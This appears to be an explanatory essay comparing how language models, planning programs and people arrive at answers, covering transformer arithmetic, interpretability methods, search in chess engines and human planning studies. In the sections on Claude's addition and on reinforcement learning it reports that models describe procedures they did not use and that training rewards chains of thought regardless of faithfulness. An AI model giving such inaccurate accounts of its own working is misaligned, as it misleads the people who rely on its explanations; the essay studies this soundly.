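# Whether large language models reason like planning agents or like people

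## How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write everything by repeating this calculation. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write at length before they answer, in prose that resembles a person working through a problem. Most people call this reasoning. Whether the word fits depends on the procedure that produces the answers, which can be compared with a person's deliberation or with that of a planning program, which works out where its possible actions lead and chooses among them by the result.

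Language models can now solve, or help solve, famous open problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day.

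Researchers still disagree about what the models are doing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, about the unit distance proof, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, suspects "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text before the answer mostly helps the model retrieve something useful from its training. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that the method works but adds that the text need not reflect what happens inside the network. None of them disputes the results, so more results of the same kind probably won't settle the disagreement. Settling it requires examining how a model produces an answer, and a small sum is a better place to start than advanced mathematics.

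### One sum, from question to answer

When a language model is given the prompt "36+59=", a program first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Each token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Where the cuts fall can affect the answer. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 36 stays whole, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 instead of 1, 234 and 567, as commas would group it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of models from 2025 on a hundred additions at each length from one to a hundred digits, and GPT-5 did significantly better when the length was a multiple of three.

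The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text: at each position the network computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector at each position up to that point, and brings in most from the positions where the two match best. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

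$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the running total once attention has made its addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of these networks, describe the running total (its usual name is the residual stream) as a channel that all the components read from and write to. One run from input to output is a forward pass.

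In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) altered the activity of particular components while models answered arithmetic questions, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They found that attention carries the relevant information from the middle of the question to its last token. According to the summary of these experiments in *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), the late MLPs at that last position then do the calculation.

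Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. No step in the traced calculation carries a one. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one, then adding the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe sums from descriptions in its training text but learned to do them by a different process, so its description need not match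 its calculation.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate, simple step called sampling then picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. Random selection is why the same question can get different answers. The new token is added to the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next forward pass. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The network keeps nothing from earlier rounds except the text and values it could recompute from that text.

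The loop hardly matters for a short sum, but it makes a long one harder because the model writes the leftmost digits first, whereas people add from right to left, carrying as they go. The model has to get any carry that reaches those digits right before it has written the rest of the answer. Bie and colleagues, who asked for the answer alone, found many mistakes in which a model wrongly carried where a column added up to 9 or wrongly failed to carry where it added up to 10. In other cases, one number had shifted sideways against the other. Both kinds of error make sense given how the model reads and writes numbers, and together they covered 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

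### What training adds

The weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, come mostly from pretraining. The network processes a vast body of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability, reducing the average of $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. Skill at arithmetic or proofs lowers this average only to the extent that it helps the network predict text.

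The training objective affects a model's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, counting the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is an old model now, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but one can still predict odd failures from what the training rewarded.

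In 2022 a Google team showed that pretrained models answer many problems better if the prompt includes examples with the working written out. Another group then got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Both methods are called chain-of-thought prompting, and the chain of thought is whatever the model writes before its final answer. Mitchell points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that the Google team expressly left open whether the network was reasoning.

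Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out their steps without being asked. Developers make them by training a pretrained model further, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more probable. This works well for mathematics and code because there is a definite answer to whether a proof is correct or a program runs. The resulting model has the same forward pass and the same loop as before, with different weights. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer, so the training rewards a chain of thought that comes before a right answer, whether or not it describes what the network computed. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning encourages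 faithful accounts at all.

Reasoning, if that is what it is, could happen in three different places, and arguments about what "the model" does tend to mix them up. It could happen within a forward pass, as with the two routes to 95, which is what Lindsey and colleagues mean when they write that a model does something "in its head". The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another there. It could also happen in the written text, where each token is an intermediate result that later passes can use. Or it could happen in a program around the model. When Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, it usually wrote a short Python script to do the long additions, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean in a comparable way, whereas Bubeck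 says that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought. A system that combines a model with such tools might be able to plan even if the network inside it cannot.

### Reading the network and changing it

An answer alone rarely shows which procedure produced it, so researchers study the model's internal activity in two main ways.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activity. They run many inputs through the network, save the vector $h$ from some layer each time, label each input with the property they care about, and fit a simple function $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ that predicts the label from the vector. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of a translation network carries information about whether the input is English or French. If it did not, the probe would keep making errors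 however long it was trained. Probes have found a lot, including, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026), information in the residual stream that the next-token predictions do not show.

But a successful probe shows only that a network contains the information, not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this on the smaller networks of the time. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well as it did on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the networks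 started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%.

Conversely, a complex enough probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with the same probes trained on random labels.

Testing whether a network uses some piece of information takes a causal intervention, which means changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model supplied Austin. It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. So they suppressed the internal activity that represented Texas and switched on the activity for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model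 answered Sacramento, which is hard to explain unless it used the state to find the capital. They ran a similar test on the addition table. The entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model was completing a journal citation with the year 1995. When they replaced it with the entry for 9 plus 9, the year became 1998.

Interventions can also mislead. If altering some information inside the network leaves the output unchanged, that information may still matter, because the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the answer. If the output changes, the researchers have found a cause, but it may be a small part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that a known circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Successes are also a selected sample. The tracing method behind the Dallas and addition results gave Lindsey and colleagues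 satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What a difference in kind would be

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can study any information-processing system at three levels, and Ku and colleagues apply his scheme to language models. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure and internal representations it uses to solve the problem. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. We can tell that it does addition without knowing anything about its gears, because the order of the items makes no difference to the total.

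When adding 36 and 59, a schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku match at Marr's computational level, since both give the sum, but they differ in material. They also differ at the middle level, the procedure that leads to the answer, where the child works by columns and the model combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits. From here on, a difference in kind means a difference in this procedure. A difference in speed or accuracy is not enough, and neither is a difference in material, because one algorithm can have several implementations, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes in setting out Marr's scheme. Procedure means what the trained network does with a question, not the method that trained it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) draws attention to this distinction because some earlier applications of Marr to machine learning had put the learning algorithm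 at the middle level.

A language model's training objective and its results don't establish how it arrives at an answer, though some popular arguments assume they do. "It only predicts the next token" correctly describes what pretraining optimises, but a model might predict well by recalling a memorised phrase, by looking up an intermediate fact (such as that Dallas is in Texas, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas), or by doing something more like planning. Similarly, if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof alone would not show that it thinks as people do.

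The definition doesn't specify how finely to describe a procedure. One person adds 36 and 59 by columns, and another adds 36 and 60 and subtracts one. Described in enough detail, these two people follow different procedures too, but nobody would conclude that they have different kinds of mind. People have also memorized that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, much as the model has. A comparison between models, planners and people therefore has to name a specific operation, such as working out a later state before acting, and then establish whether the system performs it and whether the answer depends on it.

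## What planning is

Planning means choosing an action by working out where the possible actions lead and evaluating the results. A chess player who checks how the opponent could respond before moving a bishop is planning, and so is a route finder that compares journey times. A driver who turns left at the church every morning out of habit is not planning, even if left is the best way to go. The driver is following a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation directly to an action.

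Computer scientists use several terms to describe planning. A state is the situation at one moment, which in chess means where every piece stands and whose turn it is. An action turns one state into another. A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict which state will follow an action. A goal specifies which states are worth reaching, and a value is a number for how good a state is, given that goal. Search means applying the world model repeatedly, first to the current state and then to the states that could follow from it. The record of this search branches at every choice, so it is usually called a search tree. In a step called backup, the agent passes the values of the furthest states back up the tree to score the first action.

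A planner's world model can come from a programmer or from experience. In classical planning, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner has the world model from the start, so it can list the legal actions and compute what each one does. A classical planner uses a formal description of the problem to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A person crossing a city can also plan with only a rough memory of the streets.

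### One choice, worked through

Suppose a player has two possible moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The values are all from the player's point of view.

| Move | How good the next state looks | Value after each possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 or 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 or 4 |

A myopic chooser goes by how good the next state looks, compares 5 with 3, and takes A. A planner looks one ply further, a ply being one move by one player. Since the opponent wants to win too, the planner assumes that the opponent will make whichever reply is worst for the player. This is the minimax rule. If $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the value of a state $s$ is

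$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{an estimate} & \text{if the search stops at } s\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the player is to move}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Backing up the values gives A a value of −4, the lower of −4 and 2, and B a value of 2, the lower of 2 and 4, so the planner chooses B.

A chooser can also fall in between, giving the later states a weight $g$ between 0 and 1 and the first impression the remaining weight. Then A scores $5(1-g)-4g = 5-9g$, and B scores $3(1-g)+2g = 3-g$. The two are equal at $g = 0.25$, and B wins above that. A chooser with $g = 0.2$ considers the opponent's replies but still picks A, by 3.2 to 2.8, so anyone who saw only the move would take it for a myopic chooser.

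Taking B doesn't prove that the player searched, either. The myopic chooser went wrong because its initial estimates were poor. If long practice had taught it to value A at −4 and B at 2 immediately, it would have taken B without considering any replies.

### Search with learned values

Neither a program nor a person can follow every line of a chess game to its end, so a planner has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined tree search with neural networks that estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. Its successor AlphaZero also played chess and shogi. Both programs searched using the actual rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which also learns the world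 model it searches with.

MuZero first turns what it observes into a hidden state, an array of numbers. A learned function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A second learned function gives each hidden state a value and a policy, which is a probability for every move. Training only requires the hidden state to yield accurate rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

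In board games MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current state and goes down the tree, at each step taking the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far, $P$ is the policy's probability for the action, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term steers the search towards moves that the policy favours and the search has neglected. When a simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program backs the value up along the path, updating each average. After the last simulation, the program picks a move with probability based on the number of visits.

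Averaging can approximate minimax because the search visits the opponent's best reply more often than the others. In the example above, the first simulation through A would return 5. Later ones might return 2, and then −4 repeatedly as the search settles on the opponent's best reply. The average would run 5, 3.5, 1, −0.25 and on towards −4. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of search converges on the minimax value in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

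Search still adds a lot of strength in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's Elo rating was 2292 when its policy network chose moves alone and 2858 with 400 simulations per move. According to *Chessformer* (2026), a new network design has since added over 100 Elo points to the full engine, and some versions have beaten Stockfish, the usual computer champion, in elite tournaments.

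In Atari video games, search matters less when the system chooses a move. MuZero played them well even when it followed its policy with no search beyond the current state. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already absorbed the benefits of search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested MuZero's components in a series of experiments and found that search helped mostly during training, by giving the policy better moves to learn from. A system can therefore become skilled through planning but do little planning when it acts.

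### Four tests

Four conditions together make a reasonable test of whether a system plans:

1. The system represents the outcomes of its possible actions.
2. It evaluates those outcomes against a goal.
3. Its choice depends causally on that evaluation.
4. A change in the goal or the world model changes the choice without retraining.

A beginner who looks one ply ahead and misjudges everything passes all four. A grandmaster playing a memorised opening may pass none of them.

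A network can have a world model without planning. For example, it could track the current board in a game perfectly and never represent a later one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes criteria for saying that a network has a world model, but deliberately leaves open whether the network runs any kind of simulation. Finding a future outcome with a probe is also not enough to show planning, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues about future words in language models.

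The test with a changed goal comes from animal experiments. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with poison. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, moderately trained animals usually respond to the change, while extensively trained animals keep pressing. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* gives the standard explanation, which is that a goal-directed animal considers the outcome and can adapt at once, whereas a habit changes only after new experience of the reward.

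Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) tests whether an artificial agent plans. In the version used in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), an agent learns to navigate an environment with two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The experimenters then reduce the reward of 4 to 1 and let the agent explore only the area around that end point. An agent that plans should now head for the other end point from everywhere in the environment, including places it has not revisited since the change.

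Adapting to a changed goal is a matter of degree, even for a system that clearly searches. MuZero builds a search tree for every choice, but *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that, while it adapted much better than a simple agent with no world model, it was still "a fair amount away from ideal model-based behavior". The reason wasn't clear. One possibility is that a search that stops early relies on learned values, and if those still reflect the old rewards, the choice will too.

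### Tables and copies

Someone could run minimax on every position in a small game and write the best move for each in a table. A player who follows the table would play exactly as well as the planner that produced it, without considering or evaluating any outcomes. But if a rule changes so that the reply to B that used to leave the player with 2 now leaves them with −6, a planner with the new rule switches to A, because −4 is better than −6, while the table still lists B.

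A bigger table could adapt to new goals by having a separate entry for every combination of position, rules and goal. It would still not represent any outcomes, so adapting to a new goal can't be the only test of planning.

Chess has far too many positions to list in a table, so a program that copies a planner has to generalise to positions it has never seen. Leela's policy network is such a copy. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that Leela's developers train the network to reproduce how often a tree search visited each move in games of self-play, so that it "only imitates the recorded search statistics". Like "it only predicts the next token", this describes the training but not the procedure the trained network uses. In a new position, the network might recognise patterns that tend to go with good moves, or it might have learned to do some of the searching itself.

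### Playing chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to train a network to play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, a program picks the legal move with the highest prediction. The largest network had 270 million weights and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorising them can't explain the result.

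This program is the myopic chooser with well-trained immediate evaluations. It evaluates its moves, and its choice depends on the evaluation because it always picks the move with the highest number. We lack evidence that the network produces those numbers by representing later positions. Ruoss and colleagues write that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead", which is true of the program around the network. They didn't examine the network's internals, and they mention that a transformer might learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers.

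Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, came closer to testing a changed goal. They trained a network of the same size on nearly the same positions, this time to predict Stockfish's best move directly, and had it play two variants without retraining. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the same goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture everything. The network's moves were legal 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96% in Horde, but its strategy was weaker than in ordinary chess. In tournaments against five weakened search engines, it came third of six at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960 and last at Horde.

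The network's poor Horde result comes from a comparison that is a little unfair, because its input describes only the board and doesn't indicate that the goal is different. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde at all, so the researchers had to use a version with the variant built in. Chess960 is a cleaner test, since the goal is the same and an engine can search from a shuffled start as well as from any other. The network did worse against the engines at Chess960 than at ordinary chess, but its rating against people and bots on Lichess hardly changed, going from 1550 to 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffle hurts them too.

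### A chess network that looks ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of Leela's policy network, using one forward pass per position with no search program running. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the player's second move while it is choosing the first.

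A probe could read the later move from the activity of Leela's network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This information also affects which move the network chooses. The network handles each square much as a language model handles a token, so the researchers could replace the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the later move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The effect was far smaller for most other squares.

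They also found that one component of the attention mechanism, a "head", often carries information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first. Removing that connection, one number among about 1.5 million like it, sharply cut the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops and rooks, and seem to compute what a piece could do after it arrives.

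This is good evidence that the network represents outcomes and uses them, at least in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) studied this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the information about the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though they were faint at that distance.

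The evidence that the network considers the opponent's replies is weaker. Probes detect some information about these replies, but neither study found that disrupting it had much direct effect on the choice of move. In minimax, the choice depends on the replies. Move A is worth −4 only because of what the opponent can do next. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Even so, the experiments don't show the network doing minimax, and Cruz concedes that they can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

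The network's look-ahead may not fully control its final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked in these positions much as it does in the puzzles that the network solves. When asked to evaluate the resulting positions, the network rated the one after the right move above the one after its own choice 97% of the time. The right move was usually part of a sacrifice, and the late layers lean towards safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from caution, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

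None of these three studies gave Leela's network new rules or a new goal, which Cruz lists as future work. I think calling the network a full planner would overstate the evidence, but "policy" doesn't fit either if it means a rule applied without working out consequences.

Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, provides a clearer example of learned planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that had no explicit world model but learned, through training alone, to form plans internally. The researchers could steer the agent by altering these plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced the plan in a Sokoban network to particular channels that store the future movements of the boxes and the player.

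### Plans as commitments

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes drew or even lost games it had nearly won. Its training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves got the same score as a mate in five. The network's only input was the current position, so it could not keep track of which mate it had started and might switch to another. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions.

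The philosopher Michael Bratman made commitment central to planning. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. Someone who decides on Monday to take Thursday's train to Vienna stops comparing days, has to work out how to get to the station, and turns down a dentist's appointment for Thursday afternoon. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) lists the norms that such a person follows: their plans should be consistent, they should find means to their ends, and they should not keep changing their mind. The plan can still change, but according to a review of Bratman's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one needs "a special reason to give it up".

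Committing to a plan saves effort. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines an artificial agent with limited time to think. A major function of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formally specifies when such an agent may drop a goal.

Search and commitment can each occur without the other. MuZero runs a new search at every move and continues an earlier line of play only if that line still scores best. A person can adopt a plan on a friend's advice, without working out any consequences, and keep to it for years. The four tests cover only search and can be applied to a single choice. Testing for commitment requires a series of choices, to see whether an early decision limits later ones and what it takes to overturn that decision.

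## How people deliberate

People deliberate in several ways, so anyone who says a machine reasons like a human has to specify which way they mean. Someone choosing a move in a board game may follow a line of play several moves ahead, compare how the next few positions look, or do whatever worked last time. Which they do depends on how well they know the game, how much time they have, and how much they mind losing.

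Nobody can observe deliberation directly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes how psychologists usually study it instead. They write a program that chooses by some procedure, fit it to some of a person's choices, and test how well it predicts others. This method is limited because different procedures can produce the same choices, as with move B in the earlier example.

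### Inferring a search from the moves

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used four-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, far too many to work through.

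Their program gives each position a rough value by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line. It builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the line that looks best for both players. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The program extends the first by considering three replies, worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the first move's value drops to 0.3, and the program extends the second move next. The program also discards moves that look poor, adds random error to its values, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as a distracted person might.

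The researchers adjusted the size of the tree, the rate of oversights and the other settings for each player until the program chose moves much as the player did. In games among 40 people, the fitted programs correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had held back from the fitting. Versions without a tree search did worse. The search also matched data not used in the fitting. Players took longer over positions where the program built a bigger tree (a correlation of 0.35), and in an eye-tracking test, ten people tended to look at the squares that the program considered (0.54). This makes it less likely that the program predicts people's moves through a process unlike their own.

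The fitted programs looked 4 to 6 plies ahead, counting along the best line in the tree. Depth grew with practice, by about a quarter of a ply per session among 30 people who came for five sessions and by roughly one ply per hundred games among 1,000 users of a mobile app. The 30 people gained 90 Elo points between their first and last sessions, and the researchers attribute 46 of those to fewer oversights and 36 to deeper search.

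The increase in planning depth with practice is better established than the depth itself. Players said they looked less far ahead than the estimates suggest, and earlier studies had found lower numbers. Van Opheusden and colleagues offer two explanations. Random errors add up along a line of moves, so the program's plans for later moves are imprecise. The program also stops searching at random, often well after it has settled on a move. When the researchers let it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They can't tell from the moves alone how soon people stop searching, but estimated depth increased with practice under a range of stopping rules.

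These results bear on an old argument about whether experts search further ahead or recognise more patterns. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to narrate their thoughts while choosing a move. He found no difference between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones were better at rebuilding a position from memory. William Chase and Herbert Simon later found that players remember real positions better than scrambled ones, which suggests that they store familiar patterns. In four-in-a-row, experts were especially good at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to value a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these patterns faster gives experts time to evaluate more positions, and so to search deeper.

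### Playing a game for the first time

People often face problems they have never practised. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) devised 121 games by changing the rules of noughts and crosses. Nearly all were new to the participants. Some games have larger boards, some give a player an extra piece on the opening move, and in some the player who completes a line loses.

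The Intuitive Gamer program looks only one move ahead. It scores each possible move by how much the move advances its own line and blocks the opponent's, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be chosen. To judge a game as a whole, it simulates a few games against itself in this way and averages the results.

In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. The Intuitive Gamer, simulating six games per judgement, explained 81% of the variation in the average estimates. Because the answers were noisy, no program could have explained much more than 82%. A program that searched about five plies deep explained 65%, and one that played at random explained 47%.

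Another 302 people then played some of the games, once each. Over 9,892 moves, the shallow program predicted their choices better than the deep or the random one, and it was the best single description of play in 37 of 41 games. Its predictions were relatively poor in games where completing a line loses. Late in a game, deeper programs predicted choices about as well, perhaps because there were fewer moves left to consider.

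Choosing a move by looking one ply ahead is myopic, but it still passes the four tests for planning. People who imagine a whole game look far ahead in one sense, but they seem to choose each move in it after only a brief look at the next board position.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the two findings on one scale: novices simulate quickly and shallowly, and experts search deeper. That is probably broadly right, but the four-in-a-row players were already estimated to search about five plies deep in their first session. A session contained about twenty games, whereas Collins and colleagues studied a single game, so depth may grow quickly over the first session. The deep-search program that Collins and colleagues used also evaluated positions in a more sophisticated way, so novices may differ from it in how they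 evaluate positions as well as in how deeply they search.

### Ignoring most of the tree

If someone has $K$ options at each of $N$ steps, there are $K^N$ possible sequences, so ten options at each of six steps make a million. People therefore need ways to avoid considering most of them, such as pruning, which means dropping a branch without following it further.

Chess programs prune too, but their classic method, alpha-beta pruning, is safe. In the earlier example, a program that has already found B to be worth 2 can abandon A as soon as it sees the reply that leaves the player with −4, because the other reply to A can't change the decision. People prune on much weaker grounds. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants moved around a network, winning or losing points at each step, and had to accept some large losses to reach larger gains later. Participants planned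 along several branches but tended to cut off the ones that looked unpromising. A chess player who never looks past the loss of a queen saves a lot of effort but can't find a good queen sacrifice.

People can also plan fewer steps ahead, or simplify the problem before they start. In a fast-moving task in which people traced a path through a scrolling pattern of disks, they preferred to look less far ahead rather than calculate less precisely. In other tasks, they broke the problem into parts and planned each separately.

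A more general theory, known as resource rationality, tries to derive such shortcuts from the cost of thinking. If considering a future state costs $c$, a person who considers $n$ states should aim for the highest average value of

$$\text{value of the chosen plan} - cn$$

Further thought is worthwhile only if it might improve the choice enough to justify the time and effort. Suppose one route looks worth 10 and another 4, and checking a detail could move either estimate by at most 2. Checking is pointless, because the first route will still look better. If the routes look worth 10 and 9, checking might be worthwhile because it could reverse their order.

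Psychologists have studied how people plan by using a game in which mouse clicks stand in for thoughts. Participants steer a spider through a web in which every stop holds a hidden gain or loss. Clicking on a stop reveals its points but makes them wait three seconds. In the basic version, 81.5% of their clicks continued the path that looked best given what they had seen so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They were also more likely to stop clicking when the best path was well ahead of the next best. When the experimenters put the extreme gains and losses at the start of each path, people checked the first stops on several paths, but when the extremes came at the end, people clicked along one path all the way to its end.

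The match was imperfect. People paid too little attention to the gap between the best path and its nearest rival, and they preferred to work forwards from the spider even when this gave them no advantage. The clicking may also have changed how they thought. But Kuperwajs and colleagues report similar behaviour in ordinary play. In 12.5 million online chess games, players tended to spend more time on positions where a deeper search would improve their move, and stronger players did this more.

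### Fast and slow thinking

A simpler and widely known account is dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). It divides thought into System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. The standard illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people immediately think of ten cents. The answer is five cents, and on the usual account, correcting the mistake requires System 2.

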